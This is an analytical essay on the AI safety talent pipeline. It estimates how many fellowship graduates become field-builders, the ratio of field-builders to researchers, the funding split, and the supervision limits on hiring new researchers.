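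Field-building programmes clearly matter to many people in the field, although naming a programme as an influence doesn't prove that it caused the person's career. But the survey can't show where graduates go, because most of the people it surveyed were already in the field. If five members of a hundred-person student group became researchers and the rest lost interest, all five might name the group as a major influence, but the survey would miss the other 95.

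The field-building staff in the sample may also be especially likely to credit field-building. Breaking down the answers by current job would show whether researchers and field-builders entered the field by different routes.

Asya Bergal's career stories come from nine people whose work she thinks is having a large impact. Neel Nanda, Marius Hobbhahn, Adam Kaufman and Gabriel Wu do or lead research. Kidd and Rachel Weinberg are field-builders, and Aric Floyd, who presents the 80,000 Hours video series *AI in Context*, is one too on a broad definition. The other two make grants at Coefficient Giving, Max Nadeau for technical safety and Catherine Brewer for AI governance.

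Two of the nine are field-builders if the term covers only organisers and programme staff, or five under 80,000 Hours' broader definition. Bergal hand-picked these people, so neither proportion is evidence about graduates in general.

All three field-builders had helped run groups or events early on, as Williamson would expect. Wu and Brewer had too, and Brewer's group was the effective altruism group at Oxford.

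### The figure that would settle it

None of these sources gives the share of each cohort working in field-building several years later. To find it, someone would take everyone who started a programme in a given year and look up their main job after, say, three years. The total would have to include people who had left the field or couldn't be found, or the result would have the same problem as Clay's 80%.

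The categories would need to be defined carefully. Suppose that out of 100 fellows, 60 are doing research after three years, 10 are field-builders, 10 work in policy and 20 have left. Field-builders are 10% of the cohort but 14% of those who became field-builders or researchers, and the second figure is closer to what *s* measures. Grantmakers and people who make videos should have their own categories, so that critics and defenders can each apply their own definition of a field-builder.

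People move both into and out of field-building, so counting graduates' jobs once wouldn't be enough. 80,000 Hours says that many senior staff at AI safety organisations began as field-builders, and that it has also seen many people leave promising research or policy careers for field-building. Checking the same cohort after one, three and five years would show which move is more common. Comparing cohorts would show whether *s* is falling as the field grows, which is what the defenders expect.

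Clay has already done much of the work, and he offers his dataset to people who can explain what they want it for. He lists the share of alumni still in AI safety after one, two and three years as an open question. Anyone who researches that could also add a column for field-building. Checking all 647 profiles at five minutes each would take about 54 hours.

MATS could do better, since it has a full list of its alumni. In 2024 it said it was researching where each of them had ended up, mostly from public information, and would publish the results separately. The eight-to-one ratio suggests it now has those records, and it would only need to count the field-builders in them.

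Student groups would be harder to track, because most don't keep a list of everyone who came to a meeting. But they know who their organisers were, and those are the people Williamson was worried about. Kairos, which supports many of the groups, could ask each one what its organisers from three years ago are doing now.

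## How many field-builders there are for each researcher

Few graduates of the research fellowships seem to become field-builders, but AI safety could still have too many, because people also reach these jobs by other routes. Nobody has properly counted the field-builders and researchers. The best estimates suggest roughly ten researchers for every person in a non-research job, which is far from a field made up mostly of recruiters. But in 2025 the largest funder gave about as much money to field-building as to technical research.

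### Who counts as a field-builder

Jake Mendel makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving and used to be a research scientist at Apollo Research. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), he says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, partly by pitching research agendas to promising researchers. A colleague credits him with funding dozens of projects, many by people who wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. So he both recruits people and shapes research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists him as a mentor under both field-building and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

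Other jobs are just as hard to classify. 80,000 Hours treats managing technical researchers as field-building, though others could reasonably count research managers as research staff. Many mentors also publish papers. Student organisers may give a few unpaid hours a week. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, distinguishes field-building from operations (work such as contracts and payroll) but says that the two overlap a lot.

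A narrow definition of field-building includes only people who run courses and fellowships, while a broad one includes everyone who spends part of their time helping others into the field.

| Job | People | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who don't mentor | 100 | Researcher | Researcher |
| Researchers who also mentor | 20 | Researcher | Field-builder |
| Research managers | 10 | Researcher | Field-builder |
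| Grantmakers | 10 | Neither | Field-builder |
| Course and fellowship staff | 10 | Field-builder | Field-builder |
| Student volunteers | 50 | Neither | Field-builder |
| Researchers to field-builders | | 13 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The ratio of researchers to field-builders among the same 200 people is 13 to 1 or 1 to 1, depending on how broadly "field-builder" is defined. Counting hours instead of people also changes the ratio. If each of the 50 volunteers works ten hours a week, together they do the work of about 12 full-time staff, and the ratio under the broad definition becomes 1.6 to 1.

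The main-job definition used so far is a sensible compromise. It counts mentors as researchers, counts research managers and grantmakers as field-builders, and leaves out volunteers because they are mainly students. That gives a ratio of 4 to 1. But volunteers are the people Emma Williamson was worried about, so a careful count would report them separately. Kairos's Pathfinder programme alone now supports more than 100 student organisers a semester, up from 15.

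### Headcounts

The most detailed count comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated the size of each one's staff from its website.

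Most of the 500 work on policy, governance or advocacy rather than field-building, including 50 at the European AI Office. McAleese has no separate category for field-builders and lists many of them under research. His technical list includes MATS (20 people), the field-building organisation Constellation (18) and LISA, a London workspace that also hosts programmes (10). He lists Harvard's AI safety student group as five people working on the safety of language models. BlueDot, Kairos and 80,000 Hours are on neither list.

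His figures still allow a rough separation of researchers from field-builders. Taking MATS, Constellation and LISA out of the technical list leaves about 556 researchers and 48 field-builders, or nearly 12 to 1. Adding BlueDot's seven staff and the three Kairos had in January 2026 lowers the ratio to just under 10 to 1. Apart Research and PIBBSS also run fellowships, so a stricter critic might count their 35 people as field-builders too, along with Harvard's five, which would make the ratio about 5 to 1.

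Counting grantmakers as field-builders would lower the ratio further. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, which would bring the ratio to between 3 and 4 researchers per field-builder. The number of grantmakers also depends on the definition. The staff figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about 109 people at 11 funders, probably because they include people who don't choose grants.

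These ratios rely on McAleese's list, so they share its errors. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, while McAleese had counted ten. The same reader thought he had missed several Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without calling it that. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and another reader noticed that he now estimates more than 100 for 2016. If he keeps finding researchers years late, his latest count is probably too low as well.

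Counting any academics missing from McAleese's lists would raise the ratio of researchers to field-builders, as would including policy researchers, whom the lists leave out of the technical total. Counting any missing field-building organisations would lower it.

In a discussion of McAleese's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), one reader objected that the Future of Life Institute did more policy and field-building than research. McAleese counted five people there who worked on AI policy and governance. In 2025 he listed the institute under advocacy.

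In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation made the only direct comparison, between "a few hundred" people in non-research jobs and "a few thousand researchers". That suggests roughly 10 researchers for each person in a non-research job, but it could also mean 4 to 1 (2,000 researchers and 500 others) or 25 to 1 (5,000 and 200). They didn't explain how they had counted. Their non-research group also includes communications staff and chiefs of staff, so the ratio of researchers to field-builders alone would be higher.

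Kairos and Constellation's estimate of a few thousand researchers is hard to reconcile with McAleese's total of 1,100. At the growth rates he found, the whole field would have reached only about 1,250 people by April. Kairos and Constellation may have counted fellows or more academics, and they also had a new training programme to promote.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, published the following month, lists things somebody should publish, including a reliable count of researchers, field-builders and operations staff in 2026.

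### New arrivals

Kairos and Constellation expect 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, or seven to eight for each of the 300 other fellows. If newcomers kept arriving in that proportion, the field would settle at the same ratio under the earlier growth model.

"Research" in this estimate includes policy research, and only some of the 300 will become field-builders. The estimate also counts places rather than people, so someone who does two fellowships in 2026 is counted twice.

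Kairos and Constellation separately estimate that Pathfinder and the Astra Fellowship lead to only five to ten field-building hires a year. It would be misleading to compare those hires with 2,000 research fellows, a ratio of at least 200 to 1, because most of those fellows don't yet have research jobs.

Kairos alone added nine staff during 2026, so field-building organisations must also be hiring people beyond these five to ten a year, such as researchers who switch to field-building.

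New programmes should add to the supply of field-builders. The Generator Residency planned for 15 to 30 residents and hoped to place most of those who wanted jobs within a year. If all of them wanted jobs and just over half found one, there would be 8 to 16 new hires, though not all in field-building. Kairos has since seen a "major redirection" of field-building efforts towards people who don't do research. A count of the 2026 cohorts could therefore miss an increase in the field-builder share, *s*, that has only just begun.

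### Money

Asya Bergal's field-building team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million in technical AI safety grants, up from $46 million in 2024. So Coefficient Giving spent about as much on field-building as on technical research. If there really are ten researchers for each person in a non-research job, critics can fairly ask why the money is split so evenly.

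Field-building grants also pay for research. When a MATS fellow spends twelve weeks in Berkeley writing a paper, the stipend and computing costs count as field-building.

Researchers also have other employers. By McAleese's figures, four AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute employ 140 of the roughly 600 technical staff, and universities pay many of the others. The $157 million also leaves out policy research. Bergal's team mostly focuses on AI but also funds some work on other catastrophic risks. The one-to-one split therefore exaggerates how much of the field's total spending goes to field-building.

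The split has also shifted towards research. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives combined totals for technical safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. (The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s figure of $400 million for 2025 is an outside estimate based on public grant lists.) Subtracting the technical safety grants leaves $122 million for security and field-building in 2024 and $194 million in 2025, so technical research's share rose from 27% to 45%.

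Defenders of growth-first would predict an increase, but Coefficient Giving gives a different reason for it. It says better AI models had made safety experiments easier to do, so a lack of useful research directions was no longer the main obstacle. It doesn't describe the increase as a planned move from recruiting to research.

Staffing may also have affected the split. In November 2025 Mendel's technical team had only three grant investigators, and he said their limited time often held the team back. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. At that rate, two more hires on the technical team could have changed the balance by $60 million or more without anyone deciding that field-building mattered less.

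Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion across the same three areas in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. It has not published a breakdown, but some of the largest grants are for research. Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. Kairos's $50 million, also over two years, is one of the largest field-building commitments.

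Even with a full list of grants, some would be hard to classify as either field-building or research. For example, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Older figures cover effective altruism as a whole. CEARCH, a group that studies which charitable causes to fund, tracked "meta" funding, which is money for work that helps other people do more good. It rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $117 million in 2023. Over the three years, about $259 million, or roughly $86 million a year, went to developing talent, building communities and similar work for causes such as AI and biosecurity. Bergal's team alone now spends considerably more than the whole movement then spent on this work.

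### What ratio would be too high?

Kairos and Constellation think the field should no longer mainly be adding researchers. In their view, extra researchers now bring smaller returns, especially those outside the top 10%, and the field is limited most by a lack of generalists. They deliberately avoid claiming that generalists have more impact. Their evidence is two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. If they are right, a ratio of ten researchers to one non-researcher is too high.

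Others disagree with the critics. When effective altruists were debating community building in 2022, someone said that 10 or even 100 recruiters per job opening might be justified. This could be true if the best people are far more productive than everyone else, as 80,000 Hours believes they often are.

Suppose *k* recruiters each spend a year looking for candidates for the same job, and the employer hires the best person they find. How much the extra recruiters help depends on how rare exceptional people are. In one common model of extreme talent, a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, the quality of the best candidate grows roughly with the square root of *k*, so a hundred recruiters would find someone about ten times as good as one recruiter would.

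Let *A* be the value of the person a single recruiter would find, and *w* the value of what each recruiter could otherwise have done that year. The net gain is

*A*√*k* − *wk*

which is largest when *k* = (*A*/2*w*)². Ten recruiters are worthwhile if *A* is about 6.3 times *w*, and a hundred if it is 20 times *w*. The first condition isn't far-fetched. A new researcher who is only as productive as the recruiter would have been meets it by staying for six or seven years. The second would take 20 years, or a much better researcher.

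The model favors recruiting because it assumes that recruiters never chase the same candidates and that employers can always spot the best one. If the remark applied to the whole field, with 1,000 researchers and 200 openings a year, ten recruiters per opening would mean 2,000 recruiters, or two for every researcher. A hundred per opening would mean 20,000. Somebody could think AI safety has about the right number of field-builders today and still consider a field with that many recruiters a pyramid.

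Another argument is that each step between support staff and the actual work requires a larger core team to justify it. Kairos plans to fund regional organisers, who will support student organisers, who recruit students, some of whom may eventually do research. It is also building a database to help field-building organisations tell one another about promising people. These projects may well be useful, but they are several steps removed from research.

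If each helper can support ten people, a field of 1,000 researchers has work for 100 helpers. Supporting those 100 takes ten more helpers, and supporting the ten takes one more. That makes 111 helpers in total, and however many levels the field adds, it never needs more than one helper for every nine researchers. If each helper can support only five people, the limit is one helper for every four researchers.

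The right number of field-builders per researcher varies by job. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to fund "dozens or hundreds of people" working full time, so one grantmaker per hundred researchers might be plenty, but a research manager can't give useful weekly help to a hundred fellows. A field could easily have too few grantmakers and too many people running introductory courses, and a single ratio wouldn't show either problem.

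A more practical proposal is to account separately for field-building and direct spending. Donors could then see whether money spent on recruiting led to more direct work later, without first agreeing on an ideal ratio. This is difficult at present because Coefficient Giving combines the two in its totals. Fellowships would also need to separate what they spend on stipends and computing for research projects from what they spend on finding and selecting fellows.

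Comparing counts of field-builders and researchers would require everyone to use the same classification rules. CEARCH, for example, classified nearly all grantmakers as doing research into which causes to prioritise, partly for simplicity, and believes this made that category look better funded than it was.

The closest thing to a target comes from an August 2023 survey before the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who ran or funded effective altruism's community-building and support organisations. Of the 45 people the organisers invited to take part, 41 replied, and 37 answered a question about how the movement should divide its resources over the next five years. On average, they gave 68% to direct work, 23% to community-building and field-building, and 8% to deciding which causes to prioritise.

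So even a group with many professional field-builders wanted about three times as much direct work as field-building. Respondents disagreed widely, though, and the organisers warned against relying heavily on the numbers because the group had no special expertise in allocating resources. A few respondents wanted to cap everything except direct work at around 25%, so that it wouldn't look disproportionate. Others wanted more community-building. Several found the question hard because the categories were unclear; AI policy advocacy, for example, could go in either.

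By that measure, AI safety today has too much of its money and too few of its people in field-building. Field-building received about 43% of Coefficient Giving's combined 2025 total, while Kairos and Constellation estimate that non-research staff make up roughly a tenth of the field. But the survey was about effective altruism as a whole, and some respondents thought the right split for money would differ from the right split for people.

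## How many new researchers organisations can take on

Recruiting another AI safety researcher only helps if someone can employ them. Organisations can probably take on a few hundred new researchers a year, but Kairos and Constellation expect at least 2,000 people to train as research fellows in 2026. The main shortage seems to be of people who can supervise beginners, and recruiting more beginners won't ease it for years.

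### What employers told MATS

The most detailed evidence comes from 23 interviews that MATS ran in late 2025. John Teichman conducted all of them, speaking to funders and to founders, team leads and hiring managers at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies.

Talented junior researchers reportedly keep arriving, but organisations don't have the capacity to develop them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality drops. Money doesn't remove this limit, and an organisation that grows too fast can overwhelm its senior researchers.

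Organisations therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own projects and contribute straight away. A bad hire would use up supervision that the organisation can't spare, so employers want strong evidence before they make an offer. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate and the word of a colleague whose judgement they know, ahead of credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references are nearly useless to them, because professors praise all their students so highly.

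A fellowship matters so much to Hanna partly because her mentor watches her work for three months and can then vouch for her. Employers told Teichman that even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week work trials instead, which would produce less research but let them try out four or five times as many people.

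The organisations currently want mostly people who can run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. But they expected AI tools to leave fewer junior technical jobs, and most of the technical organisations thought people who open up new lines of research would become more valuable within two years. Some of today's fellows may be training for jobs that will soon be scarcer.

Some large organisations had people free to supervise newcomers but couldn't hire because of internal rules on headcount. AI companies also have jobs putting safety research into their products, but they mostly fill these with engineers they already employ, so a fellowship doesn't help much in getting one.

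Teichman described his report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. It doesn't say how many juniors a senior researcher can supervise, and it draws on fewer interviews about policy jobs than about technical ones. MATS chose the organisations and has an interest in the results, since the report calls fellowships crucial to hiring and ends by asking for donations. However, the finding that employers can't absorb many of the people such programmes train is unflattering to MATS.

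Coefficient Giving has had the same problem in its own hiring. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it said that people straight out of university often make good grantmakers, but that it can hire only a limited number before it needs more experienced managers.

### What acceptance rates leave out

Acceptance rates are the usual evidence that posts are scarce. In 2022 someone on the EA Forum reported that Anthropic and Redwood had received about 100 applications for every technical research job in recent hiring rounds. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS had about 2,200 applicants, took about 600 of them to the final stage and made about 120 offers, one for every 18 applicants. The programme page, MATS's *Summer 2026*, also gives the figure of 120 fellows. Pivotal, another research fellowship, puts its own acceptance rate at roughly 3.5% in *Should I apply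 to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*

These acceptance rates make the field seem harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 2,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship has 70 places. Each fellowship accepts 3.5% of its applicants, but the ten have 700 places in total, so up to 35% of the applicants could get one.

It's also unclear whether fellowships are still getting harder to enter. Pivotal thinks acceptance rates have stayed about the same for two years because programmes have grown along with interest. Its own cohort grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS's acceptance rate had fallen to 4.3% in summer 2025, but its 2026 figures imply a rate of about 5.5%. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports a cohort of 98 fellows, which implies about 2,300 applicants. Applications to the summer programme therefore hardly changed between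 2025 and 2026, despite the 80% annual growth that Ryan Kidd had reported, though the two summers may not be strictly comparable because MATS changed its selection process in between. At SPAR, by contrast, applications more than doubled in six months.

A fellowship place isn't a job. If applications grew by 80% a year and research talent by 25%, as Kidd reported in *AI safety undervalues founders*, the number of applicants per working researcher would double about every two years.

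If mentors are the bottleneck, it is unclear why MATS turns away most of those who apply. Kidd's figures show that it accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Applications from would-be mentors were also growing fastest of all, at 2.2-fold a year.

Part of the answer is probably that mentoring a fellow takes much less time than managing an employee. A MATS mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week, or about 12 hours over a summer, and MATS's research managers share the work. A new employee who needs two hours a week takes up about 100 hours in a year. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, but he could hardly have managed 60 junior employees at once. Another possible reason is that some of the mentors MATS turns down are too inexperienced or work on problems that its selection committee doesn't rate highly.

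### Experienced people struggle too

Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy told researchers studying the talent pipeline that entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had made. In their latest round of interviews, the researchers talked to 18 experienced professionals trying to make the change and seven people involved in hiring.

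One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including a work trial and two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven of the professionals no longer felt able to invest in the change, and five had turned to their own projects instead.

Employers reported mixed experiences with applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. A hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. But another organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Some organisations said they would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person.

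Most of the professionals came forward after reading the researchers' first article, so the sample probably leaves out people who found the change easy. Many also wanted jobs in operations, communications or policy rather than research. But people who have managed teams for years could take some of the load off senior researchers. Several interviewees said that employers looked for signs of involvement in the AI safety community, such as attending the right events or using its vocabulary, which an experienced manager from another industry has had little reason to pick up. If employers reject good managers for lacking these signs, they are making their own shortage worse.

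### How a shortage of posts could build a pyramid

A limit on research posts could produce the pyramid the critics describe even if nobody wanted it. Suppose AI safety has *R* researchers and each can take on *a* newcomers a year, which creates *aR* research posts. If a larger number of people, *G*, graduate from the training programmes that year, *G* − *aR* of them don't get a post. They can leave the field, take a field-building job, or do another fellowship, as about one in ten fellows did in Christopher Clay's data.

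Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 600 technical staff, which is the figure used here for *R*. Kidd's growth figure suggests 0.25 for *a*. Organisations would then take on 150 new researchers (600 × 0.25), leaving 1,850 of 2,000 graduates without research posts.

Let *f* be the fraction of those 1,850 who go into field-building. The field-builder share is then

*s* = *f*(*G* − *aR*) / [*aR* + *f*(*G* − *aR*)]

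If only one in twenty takes a field-building job (*f* = 0.05), there are about 92 new field-builders and *s* is 38%. If *f* is above about 8%, new field-builders outnumber new researchers. If the programmes then double in size and *f* stays at 0.05, *s* rises to 56%, but there are still only 150 new researchers. The additional field-builders can train more people, who will compete for the same 150 posts.

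Everyone in this example behaved sensibly. The graduates wanted to do research and took the best job they could get, and the programmes hired committed people who knew the field. Emma Williamson's account of student groups depends on newcomers copying their organisers, but a shortage of jobs could have the same effect without any copying.

People can move into field-building only if somebody pays for the jobs, and there don't seem to be many of them. Kidd estimates that MATS hires about 2% of applicants for its operations jobs. If the field had 40 openings a year for new field-builders, *s* would be only 21% in the example, and 1,810 graduates would be without either kind of job. Few fellows seem to become field-builders, which is consistent with a shortage of jobs. The example could become more realistic if donors respond to the growing number of applicants by paying for many more programme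 staff.

These numbers are rough, and some of the simplifications make posts look scarcer than they are. The field's growth rate is net of departures, so if a tenth of the 600 researchers left during the year, organisations must have hired 210 people, not 150. The count of 600 may also be too low, and it excludes policy researchers, although some of the 2,000 fellows are training for policy research. Kidd puts the whole field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. If 3,000 of them were researchers, the field could take on 750 newcomers at the same growth rate, and 1,250 graduates would still have no post. It would need 8,000 researchers to have posts for all 2,000.

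Many fellowship graduates are students who will return to their degrees and don't want a post immediately. Some people do two fellowships, so the 2,000 places represent fewer than 2,000 people.

MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security, so it is unlikely that most graduates of every programme fail to find work in the field. The shortage probably affects mainly recent graduates and people from less selective programmes. Kairos (2026) identified around 80 people who had moved into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in any of its programmes. It considers that a conservative count, but one of those programmes, SPAR, now accepts more than 500 people a round.

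Using growth to estimate *a* also has a weakness. If research staff grow by 25% a year, a shortage of supervision, money or suitable people could be keeping growth to that rate. The growth figure can't show which, so the case for a supervision limit rests mostly on what employers say.

### Adding places instead of entrants

If supervision is the limit, field-building can increase either the number of people looking for research posts or the number of posts. The table shows what different changes would do in the example with 600 researchers.

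| Change | New research posts | Graduates without one |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 150 | 1,850 |
| Twice as many graduates | 150 | 3,850 |
| Each researcher can take on 0.35 newcomers instead of 0.25 | 210 | 1,790 |
| 40 experienced outsiders join, and each takes on one newcomer | 190 | 1,810 |

Doubling the number of graduates would not add any researchers. It might improve the quality of the 150 who get posts, because employers would have more people to choose from, but the selection would take more of senior staff's time.

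Research managers could raise *a* by taking over some of the supervision. Training researchers to become mentors also helps, although it takes time. Suppose newcomers need *L* years before they can supervise anyone. If the number of supervisors grows at a steady rate *λ*, then

*λ* = *ae*^(−*λL*)

With *a* = 0.25 and *L* = 3, the number of supervisors grows by about 16% a year, continuously compounded. Shortening the wait, *L*, to one year raises this to about 20%. Over ten years, the number of supervisors would grow to nearly five times its starting level with a three-year wait, and nearly eight times with a one-year wait. A programme that turned competent researchers into good managers two years sooner could therefore be worth more than another introductory course, even if it never recruited anybody.

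MATS has moved from two fellowships a year to three, which lets it train more people but doesn't directly create research jobs for them. Its new track for founders and field-builders could create jobs if graduates start research organisations, but it will mostly bring more people into the field if they start introductory courses.

Nick (2026) asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why organisations with money and hundreds of strong applicants don't create more jobs. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, answered that good applicants often lack the particular skills or background knowledge needed, and that integrating new people is harder than it looks. Nick replied that if management is the bottleneck, donors should pay for middle managers and training. He added that technology companies hired quickly during the pandemic and trained people who weren't a perfect fit.

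Nick's first reply is good and follows directly from Barnes's answer. The comparison with technology companies is weaker because those companies already had layers of managers, while many AI safety organisations are small. Another participant argued that a charity should stop hiring when an extra employee would cost more than their work is worth, however urgent the problem.

A third participant compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The restaurant could keep advertising, this person said, as long as it told people how many tacos it had. Programmes could similarly publish how many of their graduates find research posts within a year. This would help people like Hanna decide whether to apply, though it wouldn't create any posts.

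### Are there enough good applicants?

One reply is that organisations have room for more researchers but can't find people with the right skills. The person who reported the 100-to-1 figure in 2022 thought that most of the candidates were badly underqualified, and that Anthropic and Redwood would have hired more people if the applicants had been better. A reader suspected that the ratio was high mostly because the job advertisements listed few hard requirements, which encouraged almost anyone to apply.

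If this reply is right, the number of people hired is the smaller of *aR* and the number of qualified applicants. Suppose organisations could supervise 150 newcomers but only 100 applicants were qualified. Finding another 50 qualified applicants would add 50 researchers, which would be useful field-building, but recruiting another thousand beginners would add very few.

The evidence doesn't clearly support either side. Coefficient Giving often ends its hiring rounds with fewer grantmakers than it planned for, though these are grantmaking roles rather than research roles. Kidd has said that many people MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. He said this when MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, and it has become more selective since.

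In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn estimated that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. He had just founded Apollo Research, was going through its first applications, and had seen whom other organisations and training programmes were turning away. He said the figure was an intuition and hoped someone would produce a proper estimate.

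Hobbhahn's range is wide because it depends on how much help a newcomer gets. The lower figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being hired, and the higher one counts people who could do so within about six months with decent mentoring. With 150 posts, that would mean 300 capable people by the first standard and 3,000 by the second.

This largely reconciles the two views, because the lack of skills and the lack of supervisors are partly the same problem. Employers with no time to train people need hires who are useful immediately, and many applicants are unqualified by that standard. If these employers could offer more supervision, they could hire some of the people they now reject. However, nobody has checked Hobbhahn's estimate, and some applicants wouldn't become good researchers however much help they had.

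Kairos's estimates are more encouraging for the strongest newcomers. It used to expect the most promising people in its programmes to take one to three years to have an impact, and now expects five to nine months. This applies to roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of student organisers on its Pathfinder programme. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, with some people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs.

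### Founding more organisations

Hobbhahn proposed starting new organisations. He doubted that existing ones could grow fast enough, and he thought independent research suited only a few people, since many need a stable income or prefer to work in a team. Groups of two to five people could try working together for six months and disband if it went badly. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year.

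He answered the objection that mentors were the bottleneck by saying that all senior people were junior once. Some fairly junior researchers already had good research intuitions or management experience from elsewhere, and would make decent mentors given the chance. Many of the best mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had little reason to spend time on newcomers. A new organisation could give both kinds of people someone to supervise. It wouldn't need a brilliant research plan at the outset, because it could spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work.

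He thought little would be lost by failing, because most of the staff couldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. That is plausible for junior staff. But if an experienced researcher leaves Redwood to start an organisation, Redwood loses a supervisor, and the field gains posts only if the founder can take on more people than they did at Redwood. New organisations help most when their leaders come from outside AI safety or weren't supervising anyone.

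Kidd's harshest critic expected young founders to make practice tasks for training AI models and sell them to AI companies, which the critic thought would probably make things worse. Kidd replied that he knew of two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. Another of Kidd's readers worried that new founders would copy existing organisations, for example by starting a fifth company for testing models when nobody was working on some other problem. A copy would still create research posts, but they might be less valuable.

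Growth since 2023 has been much slower than Hobbhahn wanted. He assumed that 100 to 500 people were working on alignment full time and favoured growing the field tenfold every two years. Tenfold growth from even the low end of that range would have meant 1,000 people by 2025, when McAleese counted about 600 technical staff. McAleese modelled long-run growth in technical staff at 21% a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes about 12 years.

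In the same models, the number of technical organisations grows by 24% a year, slightly faster than the number of people working in them. The average organisation has therefore not grown, which supports Hobbhahn's view that new posts come largely from new organisations. However, the figures for past years are estimates, and the models would be wrong about organisations that grew quickly and then levelled off.

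Kairos plans to open an incubator for founders in early 2027, but it will concentrate on non-technical projects, so it may create few research posts. Coefficient Giving now identifies gaps in the field and looks for people to start organisations that would fill them. It says dozens of such projects need founders, including specialist auditors of AI companies and a credible scorecard of how those companies behave.

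### What new money could change

AI safety may soon have far more money. Coefficient Giving says dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Among smaller funders, Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected good people and projects to run short, and saw the prospect of more money as a reason to start training people now.

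The reply is right that people would become the scarce input, but the scarce people might be supervisors rather than beginners. Suppose a researcher costs $250,000 a year, including computing and office space. An extra $100 million would pay for 400 new researchers for a year. In the earlier example, the field could supervise only 150 newcomers, so $62.5 million would go unspent unless donors also found more supervisors. Higher salaries might attract some from outside AI safety, though they might also just move existing supervisors between organisations.

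Money still seems to limit some organisations. One reader of Coefficient Giving's recruitment post named five organisations, including Apollo, METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. Coefficient Giving replied that organisations it likes can have funding gaps because, for example, they are trying to rely less on a single donor, or Coefficient Giving's own staff haven't had time to review them. When the delay is in reviewing, hiring a grantmaker could create research posts sooner than training another researcher would.

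New money could also worsen the mismatch. Coefficient Giving says that finding a founder and helping them start an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications or renewing grants. A larger grant to an existing fellowship is much quicker to arrange. Donors with more money than time to assess projects may pay for more entrants simply because that is easier.
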